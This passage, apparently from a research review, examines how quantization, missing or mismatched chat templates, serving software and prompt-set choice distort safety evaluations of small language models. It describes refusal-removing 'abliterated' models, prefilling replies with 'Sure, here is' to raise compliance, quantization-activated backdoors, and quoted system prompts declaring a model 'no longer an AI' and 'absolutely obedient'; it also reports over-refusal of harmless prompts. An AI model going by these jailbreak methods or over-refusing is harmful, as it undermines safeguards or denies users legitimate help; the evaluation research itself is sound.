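Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls refusal. Kaya also measured how far each version moved the model along this direction just before its reply. In Qwen2.5-3B, the default build moved it towards compliance by 0.80 units, and the mirrored version moved it slightly the other way. MXFP4 also moved it towards compliance, by 0.61 units, but did not increase harmful replies. Across 15 versions of Qwen, the link between this measure and behaviour was not significant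 (p = 0.10). Across 14 versions of Llama, the link was weak (p = 0.047), and the doubled error moved the model towards compliance on this measure even though it reduced compliance the most in practice.

### What the experiment leaves open

Kaya tested only three small models, and one of them, Qwen3-4B, had no significant shift to explain. Its four artificial versions all stayed within 1.1 points of the baseline. The study did not include NF4 or GGUF files made with an importance matrix.

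Six random versions per model are also very few. Kaya's intervals account for variation across prompts, but not across random errors. The six random shifts in Llama-3.2-3B have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real build is less than two standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5-3B, the real build is nearly three standard deviations away. Kaya also chose these two cases because their real builds had already shifted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a particular error pattern can push a model in a particular direction, but not that rounding errors are generally worse for safety than random errors of the same size.

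That distinction matters little in practice to someone choosing a file. Either way, a result from one person's build may not hold for someone else's build of the same model at the same number of bits.

### Builds that failed

Quantization sometimes fails to produce a working model. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B lost 9.3 nats per token, while the AWQ build lost 0.08. The 16-bit model typically gave each token of its own replies a probability of about 72%, and the GPTQ build gave the same tokens less than 0.01%. Kaya tried again with some layers at 6 bits, but the result was just as bad, so the fault was probably in the GPTQ procedure for this model. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.04 nats per token and worked normally.

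Kaya excluded the broken build from every analysis and reported the failure. This was reasonable, because a model that writes nonsense will produce few harmful replies, which a tester could mistake for safety. The exclusion also means that Kaya's evidence on GPTQ comes from a single model.

Kadadekar's Banterhearts study reports 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds instead of the planned 12 because AutoAWQ could not produce a build of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Phi-2 performs the two main calculations in each layer side by side, but AutoAWQ requires one to follow the other.

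Phi-2 has a GPTQ build but no AWQ build, which affects comparisons between the two formats. Kadadekar classed four of the six GPTQ builds and three of the five AWQ builds as hidden dangers, but the extra GPTQ case is Phi-2. Among the five models with both builds, the count is three for each format.

Phi-2's GPTQ build did run, but its results are strange. It scored 71.0% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, while the 16-bit baseline scored 8.0%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the baseline was probably answering in a form the scoring program could not read. Banterhearts attributes the difference to answer format rather than a gain in knowledge. The GPTQ build's refusal rate, measured by a keyword rule, fell from 58.6% to 3.2%. Rounding may not be the only reason for that fall, because the two versions worded their answers so differently.

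A build can also fail only some of the time. In 10.5% of replies to 200 harmless prompts, Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B did not stop at the end of its reply and went on to write the user's next message. The rate was still 8.5% after Kaya converted the weights back to 16 bits without undoing the rounding, so the fault was in the weights and not in the software that runs MXFP4. Kaya kept this build in the study but altered the stray chat markers in its replies so that they would not interfere with the judging.

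### Recording which file was tested

If each build can behave differently, a paper has to identify the exact file. Khaybullina's study of earnings forecasts is a good example, though it does not test safety. It names who converted each of its six 8-bit GGUF files. Qwen's own developers converted three, and two prolific uploaders of quantized models converted the rest: Bartowski converted SmolLM2 and Phi-3.5-mini, and TheBloke converted TinyLlama.

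Khaybullina also pinned the revisions, which means recording the exact version of each repository and always loading that one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the GGUF revision begins with bb5d59e0, and the tokenizer revision, from a separate repository, begins with a09a3545. Khaybullina warns that pinning the tokenizer does not show which revision of the weights the converter started from, or at what precision. This applies even to files from the model's own developer.

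The study's published records also include a SHA-256 hash of each GGUF file. SHA-256 converts a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash. If a downloaded file has the same hash as the study's file, the two are identical for all practical purposes.

A matching hash shows that a file is identical to the one originally hashed, but not who made it, which checkpoint it came from, or whether it is safe. If the hash appears only on the download page, anyone who can replace the file can replace the hash too, so it is better to publish the hash separately, for example in the paper. Files with different hashes can still contain the same weights, because a GGUF file also contains descriptive information, and correcting one word of it changes the hash.

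It also matters which files the hashes cover. Kaya gives the first 12 digits of a hash for each 16-bit checkpoint, along with the tool versions and the code. With these, another team can confirm that it has the same source and then remake the builds. This should work well for simple rounding but may work less well for GPTQ, because small differences between processors could affect the adjustments GPTQ makes. Also publishing a hash of each finished build would let the team check whether its builds match the originals.

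Banterhearts lists hashes for its data files, which contain replies, scores and labels, and its software stops if a file does not match its hash. This guards against accidental changes to the results, but the list does not include the model files, so another team cannot use it to confirm that they have the same AWQ or GPTQ build.

### What a Hugging Face page can tell a reader

On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the model that a build came from in the "base_model" field, which the site uses to link the build to the original model's page. The link is useful for finding builds, but it is weak evidence of origin. Some uploaders leave the field empty or name the wrong model, and even a correct entry specifies only the repository, not the revision.

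A mistake about which model a file was made from can matter much more than the choice of format. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested huihui-qwen3-4b-abliterated-v2, a community-made copy of Qwen3-4B modified to remove its tendency to refuse. At 16 bits, it gave harmful replies to 90.4% of the 313 forbidden requests, compared with 4.8% for the original. That gap of nearly 86 points is larger than any shift Kadadekar found from quantization. If someone quantized the modified copy and left "abliterated" out of the file name, a tester could easily blame the format for the missing refusals.

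The modified checkpoint's harm rate was slightly lower at 4 bits, at 87.5%. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly erased the modification and restored some refusals. Their internal measure of how well the model recognises danger rose from 0.59 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, but the evidence from its replies is much weaker. About nine fewer of the 313 replies were harmful, which could easily be due to chance, and their keyword rule found no refusals at either precision.

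Some modifications are harder to detect. Kaya cites research in which attackers built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after someone quantizes them.

Files on Hugging Face can also change or disappear. An uploader may replace a faulty build with a corrected one under the same name, and anyone who downloads the latest version will get a different file from the one in the paper. A pinned revision solves this as long as the old version remains available, but the owner can erase the repository's history or delete the whole repository. Nobody can reconstruct a deleted file from its hash. Testers can protect themselves by keeping a copy of every build they test, which takes about 1.7 GB for a 4-bit model with 3 billion weights.

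## What happens when tokenizer files are missing or different?

Repeating a test requires both the model's weights and its tokenizer files, which turn a request into tokens. Some copies of a model lack those files or come with different ones, so the model receives a different input even though its weights are unchanged.

### The files that accompany the weights

A model's repository on Hugging Face holds the weights and several small text files. These are the ones that affect what a chat model reads and when it stops writing:

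| Files on Hugging Face | Contents | What a GGUF file stores |
|---|---|---|
| tokenizer.json, or vocab.json with merges.txt | The vocabulary and the rules for splitting text | The same lists |
| tokenizer_config.json and special_tokens_map.json | The special tokens, such as those that start and end a turn | The numbers of the special tokens |
| chat_template.jinja, or an entry in tokenizer_config.json | The chat template | The template, as one text entry |
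| generation_config.json | Default sampling settings and the tokens that end a reply | End tokens, but often no sampling settings |

GGUF stores the tokenizer and chat template at the start of the same file as the weights, so a GGUF build rarely loses its tokenizer. The conversion tool copies both from the Hugging Face files as they are at the time of conversion. If the developer later corrects the chat template, existing GGUF files still contain the old one.

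Ollama has its own template format. Whoever packages a model for Ollama can write the template in a separate text file called a Modelfile, and this template may differ from the one inside the GGUF file.

### One request in three forms

The next table shows roughly how many tokens surround the prompt "Write a phishing email" when a tester sends it to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Llama's own template, with ChatML and with no template. Qwen2.5 uses ChatML, and some programs apply it when they find no other template. These counts are for prompts with no added system prompt, sent through software that always adds Llama's start-of-text marker.

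| Part of the input | Llama's own template | ChatML | No template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| System message with two dates | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening of the user's turn | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| End of the user's turn | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Opening of the reply | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Total added to the request | 35 | 23 | 1 |

Llama's vocabulary has a single token for each of its own markers but none for ChatML's, so the tokenizer breaks each ChatML marker into about six ordinary pieces, such as brackets, bars and parts of words. Llama was not trained to treat these pieces as separators between user and assistant turns. With no template, nothing in the input shows that the request is over, so the model may continue the request instead of answering it.

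For Qwen2.5 the same fallback is nearly correct, because ChatML is its own format. It might lack only the default system prompt.

A wrong template could affect refusals because, according to earlier research cited by Kaya, refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the reply. In Kaya's own tests, supplying the first two tokens of a compliant answer raised the rate of harmful replies to undisguised requests from 6.4% to 29.0% for the 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B and from 1.6% to 10.9% for Qwen2.5-3B. These figures do not measure the effect of a wrong template, because the supplied tokens were words of an answer rather than turn markers.

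Templates can also control whether a model reasons before it answers. Prosvirnin and colleagues turned off Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode, which Qwen3's template does by starting the reply with an empty reasoning section. A generic template would omit that section, so the model would probably reason first. Their internal measure of danger recognition also depends on the template, because they take it at the last token before the reply, which is normally part of the template.

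### What the software does about a missing file

If the vocabulary is missing, the software cannot convert text into tokens and stops with an error, so it produces no misleading result.

If only the chat template is missing, the outcome depends on the program and its version. Older versions of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, substituted a generic template and displayed a warning, but versions since 4.44 stop with an error. The llama.cpp server falls back to the ChatML template, while Ollama by default passes the request to the model without applying a template. Two testers with the same incomplete file could therefore send the model different inputs without knowing it.

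Stratosphere Linux IPS's *Quantization and Deployment for Finetuned Models* describes how the project converts its models, which summarise network security incidents, to GGUF and publishes them for Ollama. The conversion script searches tokenizer_config.json for ChatML or Llama 3 markers and defaults to ChatML if the result is unclear. It then writes the template and matching stop tokens into a Modelfile. The published model is based on Qwen2.5, for which ChatML is correct. However, a Gemma model converted with the same script could get the wrong template in its 4-, 5- and 8-bit builds. Comparing those builds with one another would not reveal the fault, because they would all share it.

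Wrong stop tokens can make a model continue past the end of its reply and generate the user's next message. Rounding caused the same problem in Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B, so the symptom alone does not prove that the template is at fault.

Missing generation settings are harder to notice. Llama-3.2's settings file specifies a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. Recent versions of vLLM use these values by default but sample at temperature 1 if the file is missing. A tester can avoid the problem by setting the temperature explicitly.

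If a tokenizer file is missing, a tester can use the one from the original model. This is common practice, and vLLM's documentation recommends using the original tokenizer with GGUF files. It works well if the files come from the right model and revision. It can fail if the tester takes them from the base model instead of the chat version, or if whoever quantized the model added tokens or changed the template.

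A mismatched vocabulary borrowed from another model usually makes the model write gibberish, because the token numbers stand for different words. A wrong template is more dangerous to a test because the model often stays fluent and may pass a quick check.

Even when every file is present, the chat template may not be applied. vLLM, for example, has separate endpoints for chat and plain text, and only the chat endpoint applies the template. A test script that uses the plain-text endpoint still gets replies, with no error message to show that the template was skipped.

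### Few safety evaluations mention the problem

There are few documented cases of missing or different tokenizer files in safety evaluations. Prosvirnin and colleagues do not mention missing tokenizer files or substituted templates in their paper or its appendices, which contain only further results. Such problems are unlikely in their comparisons of 16-bit and quantized models, because with bitsandbytes every version of a model can use the same tokenizer files.

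A template difference is more likely to affect their comparison between Qwen3-4B and its abliterated copy, because the copy has its own repository and may have its own template. But it is unlikely to explain most of the gap of nearly 86 points in harmful replies, especially since the copy's maker deliberately removed its refusals.

The closest thing to a documented case comes from Banterhearts, the project behind Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds.

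### The same models in Ollama, vLLM and TGI

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) tested whether a model's safety score depends on the program that runs it. It tested Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B in Ollama, vLLM and Hugging Face's TGI. Ollama ran GGUF builds at 4 and 8 bits, while the other two ran 16-bit weights in Hugging Face's format. Every run used the same laptop graphics card and a temperature of 0.

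Each version answered 468 safety prompts. These were 100 AdvBench requests, 120 jailbreak prompts, 198 questions about social bias and 50 questions that test truthfulness. The overall score combines the four sets, and a higher score is better. For Llama-3.2-1B the scores were:

| Program | Weights | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Q4_K_M | 0.858 |
| Ollama | Q8_0 | 0.876 |
| vLLM | FP16 | 0.628 |
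| TGI | FP16 | 0.625 |

The more precise weights scored about 23 to 25 points lower, mostly because of fewer refusals. In Ollama, the model refused 88–95% of the AdvBench requests and 92.5–98.3% of the jailbreak prompts, depending on the build. It refused about 54% in vLLM and about 50% in TGI. Scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests varied by only 4 points among the four setups.

The gap between Ollama and the other programs was smaller for the other models, at about 6 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 3 to 7 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their safety scores varied about as much as their knowledge scores, so only the Llama-3.2-1B results support the claim that safety is especially sensitive to the program.

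Small models may refuse less firmly. Park, Kim and Lee (2026) report a related pattern in *Quantization Breaks the Format*, which Kaya summarises. Park, Kim and Lee began the assistant's turn with the start of a compliant answer in GGUF builds, and the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. But Banterhearts' test cannot separate the effect of size from that of model family, since it includes only two Llama models, which differ in size, and one Qwen model.

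### Is the chat template the cause?

Rounding is a poor explanation for the gap in Llama-3.2-1B's scores. The 8-bit and 4-bit GGUF builds scored almost the same, and both scored far from the 16-bit weights. If rounding were the cause, the 8-bit build should have scored closer to the 16-bit weights than the 4-bit build did.

The wording of the replies also suggests another cause. Banterhearts measured the token overlap between replies to the same prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was about 0.67 between the 4-bit and 8-bit Ollama builds and 0.74 between vLLM and TGI, but only 0.20 to 0.28 between Ollama and either of the others. Going from 4 to 8 bits changes the weights much more than going from 8 to 16 does, yet it left most of the wording intact. Something other than the weights must therefore have differed between Ollama and the other two, and the input is an obvious candidate.

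The report's abstract says the chat template caused the drop, but its table of claims lists this explanation as "supported but not proven". The test changed the program, the file format and the way of applying the template at once. Isolating the template's effect would require running the same weights through the same program with each template.

The abstract also says that GGUF files contain templates "tuned during safety training". This reverses the usual order, because the conversion tool normally copies the template from the developer's Hugging Face files. If one program's template differed from the one used in training, it should more often be Ollama's, yet Ollama had the higher score.

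The gap could have other explanations. The script may have sent plain text to vLLM and TGI, in which case the model would have received no template. Generation settings may also have differed. Ollama's documentation gives a default repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes words already in the text less likely, while vLLM applies no penalty by default. The penalty still applies when the temperature is 0. The keyword rule used to identify refusals could also have missed those with unfamiliar wording, which may account for some of the gap.

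Banterhearts ran each setup only once in this test, but it had already tested the 4-bit Llama models in Ollama with the same tasks. Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate was 7.0 points higher on AdvBench and 6.7 points higher on the jailbreak prompts the second time. That difference is about 15 replies, enough to move the overall score by 3 points, which is half the gap between programs for this model. The 23-point gap for Llama-3.2-1B is much too large to be explained by a difference of this size between runs.

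The report's formal equivalence test adds little, because even two identical programs would fail it. The test treated the two sets of replies as unrelated samples. With 468 prompts and a true rate of 63% in both, the 90% interval extends about 5 points either side of the difference, which exceeds the test's margin of 3 points. None of the 18 pairs of setups passed, which Banterhearts takes as a reason not to certify any two as interchangeable.

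Repeating the experiment exactly may be difficult because the report identifies the vLLM and TGI software only by the label "latest", which points to a newer version after each release.

### Could the program explain Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ results?

If Kadadekar ran the 16-bit baselines in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in another program, the change of program may account for part of the measured losses of refusal, which are the largest in the published evidence.

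There is good evidence that the 16-bit baselines ran in Ollama, though this is still an inference. According to *Technical Report 136*, the project's earlier work on quantization and safety used only Ollama. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which reports the same AWQ and GPTQ losses as Kadadekar, counts the 16-bit baselines among its GGUF entries and confirms that the baselines for the two 7-billion-weight models were 8-bit GGUF files. The AWQ and GPTQ builds came later and are in Hugging Face's format, and the project's report on quality lists Transformers as the software that ran them.

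The refusal rates for Llama-3.2-1B strengthen the inference. The published rates correspond to whole numbers of replies out of 220, so they apparently combine the 100 AdvBench requests with the 120 jailbreak prompts. Combining the results the same way for the 16-bit weights in vLLM and TGI gives (54 + 60) / 220, or about 52%. Both reports used the same keyword rule.

| Version of Llama-3.2-1B | Program | Refusal rate |
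|---|---|---|
| 16-bit baseline | Probably Ollama | 93.6% |
| Q4_K_M | Ollama | 90.5% |
| 16-bit | vLLM or TGI | About 52% |
| AWQ | Probably Transformers | 31.8% |
| GPTQ | Probably Transformers | 25.5% |

Two tests of the same 16-bit model thus gave refusal rates about 42 points apart, and the baseline rate of 93.6% is close to the rates in Ollama. If 52% were the right baseline for Hugging Face's format, AWQ would have lowered refusal by 20 points instead of 62, and GPTQ by 26 instead of 68. The change of program would then account for about two-thirds of the drop in refusal for AWQ and three-fifths for GPTQ.

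This estimate assumes that the model behaves the same in Transformers as in vLLM and TGI. All three can read the same tokenizer files, but neither report tests that assumption.

The program can probably explain less of the loss in the other models. Llama-3.2-3B had a gap of about 6 points over all 468 safety prompts. If the whole gap came from the 220 refusal prompts, it would be about 13 points on those prompts, compared with losses of 23 points under AWQ and 21 under GPTQ. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same calculation gives at most 15 points, compared with losses of 25 under AWQ and 48 under GPTQ. Quantization probably still accounts for some of the loss in all three models.

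The implausible rise in Llama-3.2-1B's quality scores, which reached 27.3 points on ROUGE-L under GPTQ, also suggests that more than the weights changed. Banterhearts attributes the rise to the model writing full answers to harmful requests instead of short refusals. But Kadadekar measured quality and safety on separate sets of prompts, so fewer refusals of harmful requests should not have raised the quality scores.

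A similar problem may affect the Phi-2 results. Microsoft did not release Phi-2 as a chat model, so its original repository has no chat template, but Ollama's packaged version has one. The keyword rule found almost no refusals in the GPTQ build, while a model judge classified 41.9% of its replies as refusals. A missing template could have changed both the number and wording of the refusals.

Kadadekar's internal measurements offer weaker support for the idea that much of the loss came from outside the weights. They covered the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds and the 16-bit versions of the six models, all in Hugging Face's format. In every quantized build, the internal direction that largely controls refusal was nearly the same as in the 16-bit version, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. The uncertainty of the first token did not distinguish the dangerous builds from the others either. These results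 are also compatible with damage to the weights, because a model can keep the direction but use it less.

The second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, confirmed all ten hidden or near-hidden dangers, but it evaluated replies that the same programs had already produced. Its results can show that a model complied, but not that a missing template made it comply.

The missing control would have taken little extra work, since Kadadekar had already loaded the 16-bit weights in Hugging Face's format. It would require 220 replies from each 16-bit model, generated with the same software and template used for the AWQ and GPTQ builds. The published losses would hold if Llama-3.2-1B refused about 94% of the prompts in that test, but if it refused about 52%, most of its loss would have a cause other than quantization.

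### Sending the same tokens to both programs

Kaya's comparison between MLX and llama.cpp avoids most of these problems because both programs received the same token IDs and llama.cpp did not apply its own template. Kaya also checked the number of tokens processed, which would reveal a second start-of-text marker or a prompt cut short.

Given the same input, the two programs produced similar results for the 16-bit models. The rates differed by 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B (p = 0.12) and by 0.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B (p = 0.66). The Llama-3.2-3B difference is much smaller than the 6-point gap between Ollama and the other programs for that model, which is consistent with the input causing most of that gap. But the comparison is rough, because Kaya used different programs, prompts and labels, and did not test Llama-3.2-1B, where the gap was largest.

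Even a statistically insignificant difference between programs can distort a small shift. Kaya's Q4_K_M build of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by −1.2 points from the 16-bit version in llama.cpp. Using the 16-bit version in MLX as the baseline instead would have changed this result by 2.5 points, about twice the size of the shift. Using a separate baseline for each program prevents this.

The date in Llama's template, which Kaya kept constant, may also differ. The Llama 3.2 template uses the current date if the software supplies one and 26 July 2024 otherwise, so two programs can produce different inputs on the same day. In Banterhearts' project, the Llama baselines apparently date from 5 March 2026 and the corresponding AWQ and GPTQ builds from 31 March, so their inputs may also have differed unless someone held the date constant. A different date probably has little effect on the refusal rate, but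 it could change individual replies that are close to the boundary between refusal and compliance.

Using identical tokens is the right way to measure the effect of rounding, but it bypasses the defaults that most users rely on. Someone who downloads a Q4_K_M build and runs it in Ollama gets Ollama's template and settings, and Kaya's result may not apply to that combination. Testing it requires a second run with the program's defaults, reported separately.

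Comparing the inputs takes only a few minutes. *Technical Report 136* recommends rendering the same request with the Hugging Face template and with the template inside the GGUF file, then comparing the results. For a model in Ollama, the tester should also check the template in the Modelfile, because Ollama applies that one.

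## Where do the test prompts come from, and does it matter?

Two teams can run the same model file in the same software and get different results because they used different prompts. Most tests of quantized models take their prompts from a few public collections, which differ in how explicit the harmful requests are and how serious the harm is.

### The main prompt sets

Zou and colleagues released AdvBench in 2023 alongside a method for generating jailbreaks automatically. *Q-resafe* describes it as 520 harmful instructions on subjects such as threats, discrimination, misinformation and cybercrime. A language model wrote the instructions, and many are near-copies of one another, with more than 20 asking how to build a bomb.

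StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden requests. Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote some of them and took others from earlier sets, including AdvBench, so results on StrongREJECT and AdvBench are not fully independent.

SORRY-Bench, by Xie and colleagues (2025), spreads its requests evenly over about 45 topics and adds rewritten versions, for example in slang or with spelling mistakes. Some requests are fairly mild. Agnihotri and colleagues reproduce one that asks for the meanest possible insult.

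For WildJailbreak, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected the tricks that real users try on chatbots and had language models combine them with harmful requests. Kaya found some of the resulting prompts mild, and so scores whether the model did what the prompt asked rather than whether the reply was harmful.

XSTest and OKTest contain harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. Röttger and colleagues (2024) wrote XSTest's 250 safe prompts by hand, and Shi and colleagues (2024) produced OKTest.

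Studies of quantized models use some of these sets in full and others only in part:

| Prompt set | Study | Prompts used |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Xu and colleagues | 520 |
| AdvBench | Kadadekar | Probably 100 |
| StrongREJECT | Prosvirnin and colleagues | 313 |
| SORRY-Bench | Agnihotri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 300 |
| SORRY-Bench | Agnihotri and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 450 |
| SORRY-Bench | Kaya | 120 questions and their rewrites |
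| WildJailbreak, harmful | Kaya | 200 for development, 400 held out |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | Kaya | 210 |
| XSTest, safe | Kaya; Prosvirnin and colleagues | 250 |
| OKTest | Prosvirnin and colleagues | 70 |

Even the name of a prompt set can be ambiguous. *Q-resafe* credits AdvBench to Zou and colleagues in its appendix, but its main text cites a 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues that uses the same name for a different benchmark.

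### What near-copies do to a result

A model that refuses one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse the next, so 20 such requests provide much less information than 20 unrelated ones. If a test has *n* prompts in groups of *m* near-copies, and the results within a group have correlation *r*, the test is about as precise as one with

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

unrelated prompts. With 400 prompts made from 100 questions in four wordings each, and a correlation of 0.5, that is 400 / 2.5 = 160. An interval calculated from 400 would be too narrow.

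Kaya treated each SORRY-Bench question and its rewrites as one unit when calculating intervals. For the test with prefilled openings, Kaya kept only the 562 unique requests from a published file.

### Access, revisions and subsets

On Hugging Face, users must log in and accept conditions before they can download SORRY-Bench or WildJailbreak. The owners can change those conditions or withdraw the files. A team without access might use somebody else's copy, which could come from a different revision.

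SORRY-Bench shows why it matters which version of a prompt set a study uses. Its first release had 450 basic requests, ten on each of 45 topics, and a later one has 440 on 44 topics. Agnihotri and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 450 requests, which is consistent with the first release, but their paper does not name the version.

Their paper also doesn't explain how they chose the 300 requests for Qwen3-4B, although their public code and results may show it. If a second team draws its own 300 at random from the same 450, the two samples will share only about 200 requests. Suppose the model complies with 15% of the full set. Even if every reply to a shared request is identical, the difference between the two measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a gap of 3 points would be unremarkable.

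A sample that isn't random can be worse. If the file is sorted by topic and a team takes the first 300 requests, the sample leaves out a third of the topics.

Readers can sometimes infer from the published numbers that a paper used an unreported subset of prompts. *Q-resafe* reports a baseline success rate of 0.3% for harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. With 520 prompts, one success would be 0.2% and two would be 0.4%. Unless the paper rounds down, the baseline must come from a different number of prompts.

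### The same build on different prompts

Kaya's results show how much the choice of prompts can matter, because the models, builds and main judge stay the same. The table gives the percentage-point change in compliance or harmful replies under the default 4-bit setting.

| Prompts | Start of the reply | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 from WildJailbreak | Model's own | −10.3 | −2.3 |
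| SORRY-Bench | Model's own | −5.0 | +3.2 |
| 562 undisguised requests | Model's own | −2.0 | +2.7 |
| 400 from WildJailbreak | "Sure, here is" | −1.3 | −3.3 |
| 562 undisguised requests | "Sure, here is" | No significant shift | +4.3 |
| 562 undisguised requests | Eight tokens of a compliant answer | 0.0 | +6.2 |

A tester who saw only the first row would conclude that quantization made Llama stricter and left Qwen much the same, while one who saw only the last row would conclude that it made Qwen laxer and left Llama unchanged.

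The two rows differ in both the prompts and the start of the reply, so Kaya also ran the WildJailbreak prompts with a fixed opening for the reply. Llama's shift almost disappeared, which suggests that the shift depends on the model generating its own first words. The comparison is imperfect because the fixed opening also raises the baseline's compliance.

For Qwen, the prompts seem to matter as well. With the same opening, "Sure, here is", its shift was +4.3 points on the undisguised requests and −3.3 on WildJailbreak. Based on the published intervals, that 7.6-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But this is only one comparison, chosen from several after the results were known.

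Some of the variation comes from differences in the baseline rate. The Llama build's compliance rate fell from the baseline by 10.3 points on WildJailbreak prompts and 2.0 points on undisguised requests, but the relative falls were similar, at 23% and 31%.

Disguising a question might also change the effect of quantization. SORRY-Bench makes this testable because it has plain and rewritten versions of the same questions. Kaya found no clear difference between the versions in any of six comparisons. But for Llama's default build, the 95% interval runs from −5.6 to +7.9 points, so a moderate effect of disguise remains possible.

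Agnihotri and colleagues found that their INT4 build of Qwen3-4B shifted more on DeceptionBench than on SORRY-Bench. From this, they suggest that quantization does more damage when requests are subtle or morally ambiguous than when the violation is obvious.

Their numbers give this little support. The rate rose 11.0 points from a baseline of 42.7% on DeceptionBench, the subtle set, and 4.3 points from 14.7% on SORRY-Bench, the obvious one. These are relative increases of about 26% and 30%. The 6.7-point gap between the two rises is also only about 1.3 standard errors if the two versions' replies are treated as independent samples.

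### Why one team built a new set

Kharinaev and colleagues wanted prompts that would distinguish between models better than older sets such as XSafety, which combines existing benchmarks and translates them into several languages. Some of XSafety's English questions had vague wording or cultural references that allowed more than one reasonable reading.

They therefore filtered XSafety's 2,800 English questions. For each question, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times to estimate how likely it was to refuse on ethical grounds, from 0 to 100, and dropped the question if the average was below 50. Then they removed poor questions by hand. The remaining 1,067 questions form OpenSafetyMini.

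The table shows how far the share of safe replies fell from the 16-bit baseline under each 4-bit method, in percentage points.

| Build | XSafety | OpenSafetyMini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QUIK | 0.5 | −0.2 (a slight rise) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QUIP# | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B, QUIK | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B, QUIP# | 1.3 | 5.3 |

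OpenSafetyMini shows a larger loss of safety than XSafety in five of the six quantized models, though the difference is slight for two of them. AWQ and QUIK look equally harmless to Llama's safety on XSafety, but only QUIK looks harmless on OpenSafetyMini.

With AWQ, the safety score fell by 0.57 points on the old set of 2,800 questions, a loss of 16 safe replies, but by 3.56 points on the 1,067 questions the team kept, a loss of 38. If both figures come from the same replies, the questions the team removed must have gained 22 safe replies. In the old set, these gains would have cancelled over half of the loss, and the extra questions would have diluted the rest.

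The filter makes the difficulty of the new set depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, which OpenAI can change or withdraw, so another team might not be able to build a similar set in the same way. It also removes the questions that GPT-4o would probably answer, which are most likely to reveal unnecessary refusals.

### Why a test needs harmless prompts

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that has only harmful requests. Prosvirnin and colleagues found that the 16-bit Gemma-2-9B refused 95.8% of StrongREJECT requests, while the 16-bit Qwen3-8B refused 75.4%. Gemma also refused 14.7% of the harmless prompts, compared with 4.1% for Qwen, so part of its apparent caution is a tendency to refuse anything that sounds dangerous.

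The harmless control prompts use alarming wording to test whether the model responds to what the user wants or just to the words. Ordinary questions about cooking or homework would show only that the model can distinguish them from requests for help with crimes. Quantization hardly changed the result for Qwen3-4B, which refused about 9 of the 320 harmless prompts at 16 bits, 11 at 8 bits and 8 at 4 bits.

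The harmless control prompts should also match the style of the harmful ones. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B refused WildJailbreak's harmless prompts 5.7 percentage points more often than the baseline did, but its refusal rate on XSTest barely changed. A researcher who paired WildJailbreak's harmful prompts only with XSTest could easily have concluded that the quantized model had become better at recognizing harm.

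Compliance with harmful prompts fell more, by 10.3 points, but the larger fall does not necessarily mean an improvement, because a rate near 50% can move more easily than one near 90%. Odds allow for this difference. The odds of compliance are the number of prompts the model complied with divided by the number it did not.

| WildJailbreak prompts | Odds at 16 bits | Odds at 4 bits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
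| Harmful | 180 / 220 = 0.82 | 139 / 261 = 0.53 | −35% |
| Harmless | 190 / 20 = 9.5 | 178 / 32 = 5.6 | −41% |

The odds of compliance fell by a similar proportion for harmful and harmless prompts, as one would expect if the build had become more likely to refuse anything written in the jailbreak style. The evidence for harmless prompts is thin because Kaya had not planned that comparison in advance, and it rests on 17 new refusals against 5 that disappeared (p = 0.017 before any correction).

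Qwen3-4B changed in the opposite direction. Its 4-bit build's refusal rate on the harmless jailbreak-style prompts fell by 8.6 points, and its compliance with the harmful ones rose by 3.8 points, though the rise was not significant after correction. Reporting only the results on harmful prompts would make one model look safer and the other more dangerous, when both may only have changed how they respond to jailbreak-style writing.

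### System prompts

A system prompt comes before the user's request and can change the model's behaviour. *Q-resafe* uses two system prompts. One tells the model to be helpful and "always execute users' instructions". The other tells it that it is no longer an AI language model and should be "absolutely obedient".

The study used the obedient prompt only for models trained on ten examples that teach obedience. It used the other prompt for models trained on ordinary chat and for models trained on ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded with Llama-2-7B-Chat. LLM-QAT retrains all the weights during quantization, while QLoRA trains a small set of extra weights on top of a 4-bit model.

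| Version | Ordinary chat | Obedience examples, obedient prompt | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM, 4-bit | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| LLM-QAT, 4-bit | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |
| 16-bit, with the same training | Not reported | 68.2 | 50.0 |

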